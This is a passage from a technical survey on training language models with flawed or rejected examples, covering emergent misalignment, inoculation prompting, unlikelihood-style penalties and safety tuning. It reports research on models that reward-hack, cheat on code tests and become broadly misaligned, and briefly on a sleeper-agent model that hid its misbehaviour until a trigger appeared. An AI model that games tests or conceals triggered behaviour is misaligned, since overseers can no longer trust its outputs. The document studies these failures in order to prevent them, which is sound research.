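### Imitating wrong reasoning

Surprisingly, given these results, a model can learn more from wrong answers than from right ones. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-8B to generate reasoning traces for math problems, and sorted the traces by whether the final answer was correct. They then ran ordinary SFT on five other models, using either correct traces or the same number of incorrect ones, with no label and no penalty. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three general reasoning benchmarks and on four math benchmarks.

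| Model | General, before training | General, correct traces | General, wrong traces | Math, correct traces | Math, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 19.7 | 20.5 |

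Training on wrong math traces improved math scores about as much as training on correct ones, and it improved general reasoning scores by 12 points more on average. A mixture of both kinds did almost as well on the general benchmarks as wrong traces alone. When the traces came from a general-knowledge test instead, training on wrong ones improved math scores by only 2 points more than training on correct ones.

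Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety. Correct solutions tend to follow a few templates, which a model can memorise, while failed attempts go wrong in many ways and still contain a lot of valid reasoning. The training loss on wrong traces fell more slowly. The resulting models also kept more options open while reasoning, using words like "maybe" and "wait" more often. Tian and colleagues turned this into a training method that gives each example a weight

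$$w_i = \alpha\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much the example's loss fell over the last pass through the data, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Examples that the model is slow to learn get more weight, and early in training these are mostly wrong traces. For the 7B model, the weighting raised the general average from 65.6% with plain mixed data to 67.3%, and the math average from 52.7% to 55.2%.

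There are reasons to doubt that the errors themselves helped. Tian and colleagues had another model classify what was wrong with the 3,660 failed math traces, and it put 2,599 of them in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests a problem with checking the answer rather than with the reasoning. If so, many of the "wrong" traces may have been sound. Failed traces also tend to come from harder problems, which might be better training material whether or not the answer is right. Exploration isn't always good for a student model, either. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that removing the most frequently branching traces from a training set raised average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks by 3.6%.

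### Mistakes and misconduct

The subject of the answers can't explain why one kind of imitation helps and the other does harm, because Wang and colleagues found misalignment in math and science, among other fields. The way the wrong answers were produced is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues asked a model to write incorrect answers on purpose, while Tian and colleagues collected failed attempts by a model that was trying to get the answer right. A competent person making an honest mistake might write a long solution with one false step, but thousands of confident wrong answers are more like the work of someone who doesn't mind misleading people.

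Imitating harmless answers can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about taste, paired with answers that expressed odd preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while training on popular preferences had no such effect. What the answers imply about the person giving them seems to matter more than any harm they could do.

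This account is still a guess, because Tian and colleagues measured only accuracy. A model could improve on all their benchmarks and still advise users to rob banks, and nobody has checked whether theirs gives such advice. The account also doesn't settle what to do with the bank's rejected replies. Like the math traces, the replies came from a model that wasn't told to fail, but like the bad financial advice, they mislead customers about money.

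### Satisfactory examples can mislead too

A developer who discards every failure avoids emergent misalignment but can still end up with a misaligned model. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were all appropriate to their questions. The answers in one dataset encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. Those in another recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, and those in a third gave factual descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and a language-model judge had removed the few it considered misaligned. The team then asked the models similarly structured questions about people, where the same behaviour would be wrong.

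| Behaviour tested | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |

The two Llama models gave unsafe answers to more than 20% of the physical-safety questions before training, and training added at most 6.3 percentage points. Bakman and colleagues deliberately made their test questions challenging, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen by chance. But they also found the effect in Dolly, an existing public fine-tuning dataset.

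This is quite different from emergent misalignment. On Betley and colleagues' questions, none of the models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a general safety test would have missed the problem. General safety examples didn't reliably prevent the problem, even when they outnumbered the training data four to one. The models represented the test and training questions similarly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both representations in much the same way.

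This is a practical case of the problem that Gold's learners face. A model that has only seen examples in which researchers are told to keep their data can adopt the rule "always keep the data", and nothing in the training set contradicts it. Either a rejected answer or a good answer to a question about a mobile app's user data could contradict the rule. Bakman and colleagues had success with good answers, mixing in aligned examples from the affected area. Their result therefore supports covering more situations, and only indirectly supports keeping unsatisfactory responses in the training data.

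### Imitation with a label

If the trouble with imitating failures is that the model can't tell them from successes, the developer can mark which is which. Each response gets a label $z$, such as "good" or "bad", which goes into the prompt, and SFT runs on everything:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, z_i)$$

When the model is in use, the prompt always includes the label "good". At the optimum, the policy given "good" is the success-conditioned policy, which rejection fine-tuning also targets, and the policy given "bad" is the failure-conditioned one.

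With unlimited data, the labelled failures therefore add nothing to what the model learns from the good replies. They might help when data is limited, because the same weights produce both kinds of reply. The model can learn how the bank talks to its customers from all hundred replies, and the label only has to account for the difference between a promise and an honest answer. Sharing weights is also risky, because the model has been trained to make promises and only the label keeps it from making them. If someone uses the model without the label, the training hasn't determined which kind of reply it should give.

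Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a good and a bad answer to the same question into one training sequence. For example, a question about how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old is followed by "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and a better one. Other templates use fuller wording or put the good answer first. The loss excludes the feedback words, so the model learns to predict only the answers. When the bad answer comes first, it is in the model's context as the model predicts the good one, so the model can learn from the contrast. After training, the model is prompted with the question followed by "Good:".

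Liu and colleagues describe the loss in two ways. In one description, it covers every token that isn't feedback, so the model also learns to write bad answers after "Bad:". In the other, it is averaged over the last answer in the sequence, so a bad answer that comes first would serve only as context. They also hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random, because the two answers are often so similar that the model could otherwise do well by copying the first one with small changes.

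The study used human comparisons as training data, so a "bad" answer is only the worse of two, not necessarily one that fails a specification. It trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the OPT models, all far weaker than current ones. For the evaluation, 75 hired people compared summaries of Reddit posts for accuracy, coherence and coverage. The table gives the average result in percent.

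| Chain of Hindsight compared with | Preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | 57.5 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| SFT on the better answers | 44.0 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| SFT with a label on each single answer | 42.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| SFT with a penalty on the worse answers' tokens | 61.7 | 17.0 | 21.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 |

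The lead over single labels suggests that showing the bad answer alongside the good one helped. The penalty did very badly, with a result close to that of the model before any fine-tuning. On this evidence, imitating bad answers under a label was much safer than lowering the probability of their tokens, at least with the form of penalty that Liu and colleagues used.

Quark, a method from 2022, sorts a model's own samples into bands by reward and trains the model on them, with a special token before each sample to mark its band. It then generates new samples using the token for the best band. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied similar labels to pretraining text. Tan and colleagues cite that work as evidence that descriptive labels on pretraining text can make the finished model better aligned.

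### Inoculation prompting

All these methods need someone to sort the good responses from the bad. Inoculation prompting, a technique two groups published in October 2025, avoids this (Tan and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). The developer leaves the flawed responses as they are and adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flaw. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the flaw mostly disappears.

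Tan and colleagues' simplest test used math answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits from this data. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. The instruction also worked when added to only part of a dataset. After training on half Spanish and half French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the prompts for the Spanish half included the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

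The same method nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and the odd tastes in music and art. When tested without that line, the models very rarely gave misaligned answers, but they still wrote insecure code. Because the instruction described malice in general, it kept the misalignment from spreading beyond the code without stopping the models from learning to write insecure code.

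The likely mechanism follows from the SFT gradient, which pushes a target up in proportion to $1-p$. If we treat each of the bank's replies as a single token, the flat promise has a probability of 0.6, so training on it pushes its logit up by 0.4. If the prompt says "Always tell customers that their loan will be approved", the promise might already have a probability of 0.95, and the push shrinks to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn, and it learns that little with the instruction present. Several of Tan and colleagues' experiments support this. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the flaw had no protective effect. After they had taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching experiment with a character who writes in capitals worked less well.

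Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn something useful from the flawed data, trying several instructions on each of four tasks. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the flaw before training and how well it protected against the flaw afterwards.

| Task | Flaw in the training responses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
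| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher scores whenever a review mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | Always agreeing with the user's answer | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Harassment | 0.69 |

In the coding experiment, every training response cheated on the test, yet with two of the four instructions, Qwen-2-7B wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It had presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating code. On the restaurant reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Adding such an instruction to data without the flaw did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, but it made the Reddit model worse at following instructions in general.

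Both groups also report failures:

- Small changes of wording matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" did much less.
- The correlation in the table is no help with a model that doesn't follow the instruction in the first place. Qwen-2-7B never cheated when asked to, so Wichers and colleagues had to measure the coding correlation on a different model.
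- The protection may weaken as training goes on. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this on the coding and Reddit tasks.
- In two of their six models, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. One of the two also became more likely to comply with harmful requests in general.
- The flaw remains within reach. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model with a short system prompt about the security of its code, which neither appeared in training nor asked for anything malicious.

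Later work has added to this list. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out bad advice or general malice often fail, possibly because the model refuses them. The best of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that statements resembling the training instruction can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. It also cites evidence that part of the protection comes from having any fixed prompt in training. Both groups' experiments suggest that this part is small, since irrelevant instructions worked much worse. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding clean examples to the training data as a remedy. Some have neutral or unrelated prompts, and others have prompts that negate the instruction or tell the model to reject it, so that the model has to attend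 to what the instruction means.

Anthropic has disclosed in its risk reports that it used inoculation on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) in reinforcement learning.

### Misaligned outputs as negatives

Inoculation makes the bad responses less influential but never tells the model that they are bad. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, combined imitation with a term that does. He fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on code that cheats, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. During training, a frozen copy of the model reviewed the answers that the model gave to other questions and judged whether they were ethical. Each answer that failed became the rejected half of a preference pair, with an ethical alternative as the other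 half. The total loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

where the second term is a preference loss, direct preference optimization, that favours the better answer in each pair over the worse. The model went on imitating the cheating code while the second term pushed it away from its own misaligned answers elsewhere.

Kolář compared this with other methods over five runs each. A larger Qwen model gave alignment scores out of 100 to the answers to 24 harmless questions.

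| Method | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Emergent Alignment | 91 ± 0.7 |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 90 ± 0.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Constitutional AI (self-critique against written principles) | 87 ± 2.0 |
| Training the model to confess | 86 ± 1.5 |
| No countermeasure | 85 ± 2.1 |

The model learned to cheat on code as well as it did without the extra term, and training took only about 3% longer. In another experiment, the method restored alignment from every stage of the misaligned model's training. Kolář calls the negative examples critical because attempts to steer the model with SFT alone failed. That would be direct evidence for the value of failures, but he gives no numbers or details for those attempts. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reversed emergent misalignment in the much larger GPT-4o using only SFT on good examples.

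The scores are also hard to interpret. The best method scores only six points higher than no countermeasure, and Kolář found that the judge gives 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagrees with. A model could therefore gain several points by sounding more agreeable to the judge. The best method's lead over steering the model's internal activity is within the error margins.

The method failed on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model gave no misaligned answers, so the review produced no negative examples. Once the trigger set off the bad behaviour, the review detected it and the training corrected it.

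## How can a loss penalise an unsatisfactory response token by token?

Kolář's extra loss term lowered the likelihood of a bad answer relative to a better one. A loss can also lower the likelihood of an unsatisfactory response without comparing it with a better one.

### Fine-tuning in reverse

SFT minimises −log p for each target token. The simplest way to discourage a response is to minimise log p instead, which researchers call gradient ascent because it increases the usual loss. However, log p has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of the flat promise C from 0.6 to 0.06 lowers it by 2.3, and so does every later tenfold cut.

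The gradients show the same thing. Write $c$ for the penalised token and $j$ for any other. The softmax function has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_c\,p_j$$

The derivative of $\log p_c$ is $1-p_c$ with respect to the logit of $c$ and $-p_j$ with respect to every other logit $j$. A step of gradient descent on $\log p_c$ therefore lowers the logit of $c$ by $1-p_c$ and raises every other logit by $p_j$, each times the learning rate. As $p_c$ approaches zero, $1-p_c$ approaches 1, so training keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength to suppress a response that the model would almost never give.

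In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ways to make a model forget chosen training examples and found that gradient ascent ruined the model's general abilities within tens of steps.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed minimising $-\log(1-p_c)$ instead. This loss is zero when $p_c$ is zero and can't go lower. Its derivative with respect to $p_c$ is $1/(1-p_c)$. Multiplying by the softmax derivatives and reversing the sign gives the movement of each logit:

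$$\Delta z_c \propto -p_c \qquad\qquad \Delta z_j \propto +\,p_j\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

These are the gradient-ascent movements multiplied by $p_c/(1-p_c)$, so for a single token the two losses push in the same direction and differ only in strength.

Suppose that each of the bank's four replies is a single token with its own logit, and that the developer penalises C.

| Reply | Label | Probability | Logit change, minimising log p | Logit change, unlikelihood |
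|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | satisfactory | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| B | satisfactory | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.15 |
| C | unsatisfactory | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| D | unsatisfactory | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.15 |

The probability of D also rises, although D breaks the rule too. Both losses raise the probability of each alternative to C according to how likely it already is, regardless of its label. With a learning rate of 1, one unlikelihood step lowers C from 0.60 to 0.40 and raises D from 0.10 to 0.14, so the model makes a promise 54% of the time instead of 70%.

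The losses behave very differently as C becomes rare:

| Probability of C | log p | Downward push | −log(1 − p) | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the developer adds D to the penalised data and averages the unlikelihood loss over the 60 copies of C and 10 copies of D in the hundred samples, D's logit still rises by 0.11 on the first step. The penalty on C raises D's logit more than the small penalty on D lowers it.

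Penalising the combined probability of all the bad options works. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) does this for a model that translates sentences into a formal language. At each step, a program checks the model's 32 most likely next tokens against the grammar. The loss is $-\log(1-m)$, where $m$ is the total probability of those that the grammar forbids. In the loan example, $m$ is 0.7, and the logits move by +0.47, +0.23, −0.6 and −0.1. These changes are identical to the first step of rejection fine-tuning on A and B, because making all the failures less likely is the same as making a success more likely. The method requires a complete list of the failures, which a grammar can supply for the next token, but nobody can list every way to promise a loan.

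In practice, developers add the penalty to ordinary SFT on satisfactory responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

The SFT term pushes D down by 0.1, and the penalty on C pushes it up by $0.15\alpha$. D therefore falls on the first step if $\alpha$ is below 2/3 and rises if $\alpha$ is above 2/3.

Real responses have many tokens, which raises the question of what $p$ should be. The probability of a whole response is usually too small to be useful. At 0.005, as in the earlier fifty-token example, the unlikelihood push would be about 1/200 of the gradient-ascent one. The usual loss treats each token separately, given the tokens before it:

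$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

### Repetition and contradiction

Welleck and colleagues invented the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They had the model continue a passage, found the repeated sequences and penalised only the tokens in them. Fewer than 1,500 such updates substantially reduced the repetition. Repetition is an easy case for the loss because a program can find the tokens at fault.

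Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood loss to contradictions. They took sentence pairs that people had labelled for a study of logical inference. If the second sentence followed from the first or was neutral, they used the ordinary likelihood loss to train a dialogue model to produce it. If it contradicted the first, as "I love running" contradicts "I do not like running", they applied the unlikelihood loss to each of its tokens. About 110,000 of the training pairs were contradictions.

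The table compares this model with one that had only likelihood training on ordinary dialogue. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a higher number means a less likely sentence. The last two columns show how often a consistent sentence was more likely than a contradictory one under each model.

| Second sentence | Perplexity, likelihood only | Perplexity, with unlikelihood | Preferred, likelihood only | Preferred, with unlikelihood |
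|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, from the same dialogue | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Follows, from another dialogue | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicts | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

The likelihood-only model assigned lower perplexity to contradictions than to neutral sentences, probably because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradictions about twentyfold, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was smaller with whole conversations as context. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model assigned lower perplexity to the neutral sentence 70% of the time, up from 37%.

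The comparison model wasn't trained on the consistent pairs, so they may account for some of the gain in the last column, but they can hardly explain the jump in the perplexity of contradictions. More importantly, these tests measure the probability the model assigns to given sentences, not whether it contradicts itself in the text it generates.

### Most tokens in a bad response are harmless

Penalising every token makes sense for a sentence that is wrong as a whole, but not for one such as "The bank will review your application and approve it", where only the end breaks the rule.

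Unlikelihood penalises the harmless part of a response especially heavily. Suppose the model gives the harmless word "will" a probability of 0.9 after "The bank", and gives "approve" a probability of 0.3 where it occurs. The downward push on a penalised token's logit equals the token's probability $p$, so it is 0.9 for "will" and only 0.3 for "approve". Gradient ascent has other faults, but it would push "will" down by 0.1 and "approve" by 0.7.

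Satisfactory replies with the same opening repair only part of the damage. If "The bank will" begins equally many satisfactory and unsatisfactory replies, the combined loss on "will" is $-\log p - \alpha\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model would learn to continue "The bank" with something other than "will" half the time. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the optimal probability of "will" is 0.99, which does little harm, but the penalty on "approve" is also a hundred times weaker.

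*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection and gives punctuation and spaces as examples of the tokens that the loss penalises most. It describes the result as exploding gradients. The loss does grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1, but the description is too strong for the logits, because the gradient on each logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

### CRINGE: a replacement for every token

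One way to address this problem is to keep penalising every token but control which tokens gain probability in its place. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares each token of a negative example with a plausible alternative from the model itself. CRINGE stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". The method handles each token as follows.

1. Run the model on the text so far to get a logit for every possible next token.
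2. Take the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the negative token.
3. Sample one of them according to their softmax probabilities, and call its logit $s^{+}$.
4. Compute the loss from $s^{+}$ and the negative token's logit $s^{-}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\bigl(1+e^{\,s^{-}-s^{+}}\bigr)$$

Positive examples get the ordinary likelihood loss, and a weight $\alpha$ again balances the two losses. The gradient lowers the negative token's logit and raises the sampled token's logit by the same amount, $p^{-}/(p^{-}+p^{+})$, and leaves the other logits unchanged. If C is the negative in the loan example and the method samples A, this amount is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It becomes small once C is much less likely than A.

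CRINGE doesn't identify which tokens are at fault. It still lowers the probability of "will" in the near miss, although that probability moves to another word to which the model gives a high probability there, such as "can". CRINGE also relies on the model's own predictions to choose the replacement, so with $k = 3$ in the loan example, the replacement for C would be the soft promise D a quarter of the time.

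Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on a 400-million-parameter dialogue model that had learned from Reddit to answer abuse with abuse. They fine-tuned it on safe and toxic comments, then gave it toxic messages and used a classifier to judge its replies. A second experiment used human-labelled contradictions. For the last row of the table, they had the trained model write new replies, labelled these with a classifier, added them to the data and trained again.

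| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

None of this hurt the model on ordinary conversation, where the overlap between its replies and human ones stayed the same or rose slightly. The 99.9% is probably too high, because the classifier that graded the safety test had also labelled the extra training data, but a different toxicity detector gave the same ranking. On a third task, in which users had marked a larger model's replies as good or bad, CRINGE beat unlikelihood by only 17.8 to 17.5 on overlap with good human replies. Its advantage was clearest where the negative examples all shared one obvious fault.

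### CUT: finding the tokens at fault

A person who rejects a response can usually say why, and the explanation can help locate the mistake. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses such explanations in a method called contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT). Its data consists of prompts, responses and written judgements, such as "This reply promises approval before the review". CUT assumes that a token which causes the problem will have a higher probability when the judgement is included in the model's input than when it is left out.

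For an unsatisfactory response, the method has four steps.

1. Put the real criticism $j^{-}$ in the prompt and compute the probability of each token of the response.
2. Replace the criticism with false praise $j^{+}$ and compute the probabilities again.
3. Flag each token whose probability with the criticism is more than $\lambda$ times its probability with the praise.
4. Apply the unlikelihood loss to the flagged tokens and the ordinary likelihood loss to the rest.

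If $U$ is the set of flagged positions in a response of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{t\notin U}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}) + \sum_{t\in U}\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,j^{-},y_{<t})^{\gamma}\,\log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The factor with the exponent $\gamma$ raises the penalty for tokens that fit the criticism well. In the near miss, "will" might have a probability of 0.9 under both judgements, while "approve" has 0.4 under the criticism and 0.1 under the praise. With $\lambda = 1.2$, CUT flags only "approve".

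A second loss trains the model to give satisfactory responses to the prompt alone, and unsatisfactory ones to the prompt with the criticism attached. The criticism acts as a label on the unsatisfactory responses the model learns to imitate. CUT also trains the model to imitate the unflagged part of each unsatisfactory response without any label, so if the detection step misses the word that breaks the rule, training makes that word more likely.

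Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters on 1,317 existing judgements. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the chat version's win rate rose from 81.1% to 90.7%. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.4% to 52.6%. Labelling the responses with their judgements, without any penalty, lowered these scores to 36.7% and 39.0%. The plain pretrained version's win rate rose much more, from 1.9% to 61.1%, but it could barely follow instructions beforehand, so much of that rise may come from learning to answer at all.

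When Xu and colleagues removed the detection step from CUT, and so penalised every token of the unsatisfactory responses, including the harmless ones, training failed to converge and the model scored zero on both test tasks. Li and colleagues had penalised every token without this problem. One likely reason is that their consistent sentences used much the same words as their contradictions, so training on the consistent sentences kept those words probable. The general-instruction data for CUT contained no satisfactory responses that could do this. But the summarisation data did, and training failed there too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

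CUT depends on the quality of the criticism. It worked badly with a public set of judgements that mostly praised the responses, and much better after GPT-4 had rewritten them as critiques. Xu and colleagues also ran it in rounds on the chat model's own responses, with GPT-4 as the critic. The win rate reached 91.7% after four rounds and fell to 90.7% after the fifth.

### Finding them without a critic

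Several methods from 2026 try to locate the tokens at fault without a written judgement. *Pivot-SD* (2026) trains models that fill in text in any order, and penalises failed solutions only at selected "pivot" tokens, so that valid algebra elsewhere in the solution is not penalised. *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises only confident tokens near the end of a failed response, where it reports that problems tend to occur. That rule would suit the near miss, but not a reply whose mistake is its opening "Yes".

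Pei and colleagues replace the criticism with an instruction to reason badly. The model solves a math problem and then writes a prompt designed to bring out flawed reasoning on it, such as a request to act as a careless reasoner. Two frozen copies of the model score each token of the solution, one with the bad prompt and one without, and the method penalises the token in proportion to

$$G_t = \max\bigl(0,\; \pi_{\text{neg}}(y_t) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\bigr)$$

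They also replace $-\log(1-p)$ with $1/(2-p)$, which pushes the logit down by $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$. This push approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so a comma with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01 instead of 0.99. Another term keeps the model close to the reference, and without it training collapsed partway through.

Average scores on seven math benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The method probably doesn't work by finding flawed reasoning, because it did about as well when Pei and colleagues replaced the bad-reasoning prompt with irrelevant Wikipedia articles. By their measure, the gate gave style tokens between 2.6 and 3.5 times as much weight on average as tokens that matter to the task, although other weighting schemes did worse. The method doesn't check whether a solution is wrong, so its results provide little evidence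 about the value of failures that a grader has identified.

### Does the penalty add anything to good examples?

Many of these experiments change the good examples and the penalty together, but Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*. They first fine-tuned math models on 50,000 correct solutions from a stronger model, choosing ones to which the student model assigned low probability. They then repeated the training with an added unlikelihood penalty on 50,000 wrong solutions to which the student assigned high probability. The penalty applied to every token and had a small weight to keep training stable. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, for a single attempt and for at least one success in many attempts (128 on most benchmarks).

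| Training data | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, many attempts | 7B, one attempt | 7B, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correct solutions | 20.2 | 64.0 | 35.7 | 76.6 |
| Selected correct solutions | 26.2 | 69.0 | 38.8 | 80.6 |
| Selected, plus penalised wrong ones | 25.6 | 69.4 | 37.0 | 79.1 |

Better positive examples account for all of the improvement in single-attempt scores. Adding the penalty slightly lowered three of the four scores. The penalty was meant to keep a range of solutions available for later reinforcement learning, and after that training the smaller model scored 29.0 with the penalty and 28.4 without it. This is weak support for penalising 50,000 wrong solutions, though a penalty on every token of a long solution is also the version most likely to penalise harmless tokens.

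### Learning safety from unsafe responses

Penalties look much better in an experiment on harmful requests. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good responses and up to 1,000 toxic prompts with harmful responses. The harmful responses came from a version of the same model with no safety training. The data contained no safe replies to toxic prompts.

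Lu and colleagues tried two penalties. The first is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the whole response. Taken literally, this would have almost no gradient on a long response, so they presumably adjust for length. The second takes account of meaning. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, weighted by how far apart the tokens' embeddings are. The second penalty trains the model to increase this distance between its predicted distribution and the unsafe token.

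Suppose that "approved" is the unsafe token, that "granted" is at a distance of 0.2 from it and that "reviewed" is at 0.9. Moving a tenth of the probability from "approved" to "granted" increases the earth mover's distance by 0.02, and moving it to "reviewed" increases it by 0.09. Unlikelihood would treat the two moves as equally good. In place of the exact distance, Lu and colleagues use a simpler quantity derived from a lower bound:

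$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}} = -\sum_t \Bigl\lVert\, e_{y_t} - \sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,e_v \Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length 1. The loss for each token can't go below −4, so it avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent.

The table shows the number of harmful responses to 518 test prompts, summed over four benchmarks. For comparison, the last column shows the result of ordinary SFT on safe responses that a stronger model wrote to the toxic prompts.

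| Model | Toxic prompts in training | −log(1 − p) penalty | Semantic penalty | SFT on safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Llama 7B | 500 | 13 | 1 | 27 |
| Llama 7B | 100 | 55 | 5 | 80 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 500 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Llama 13B | 100 | 74 | 6 | 75 |

With 100 toxic prompts, penalising unsafe responses by their meaning worked far better than imitating safe ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can learn more from failures than from the same number of successes. The semantic penalty also didn't reduce performance on ordinary instructions, where the 7B model's win rate was 57.4%, against 56.1% for SFT without any safety data.

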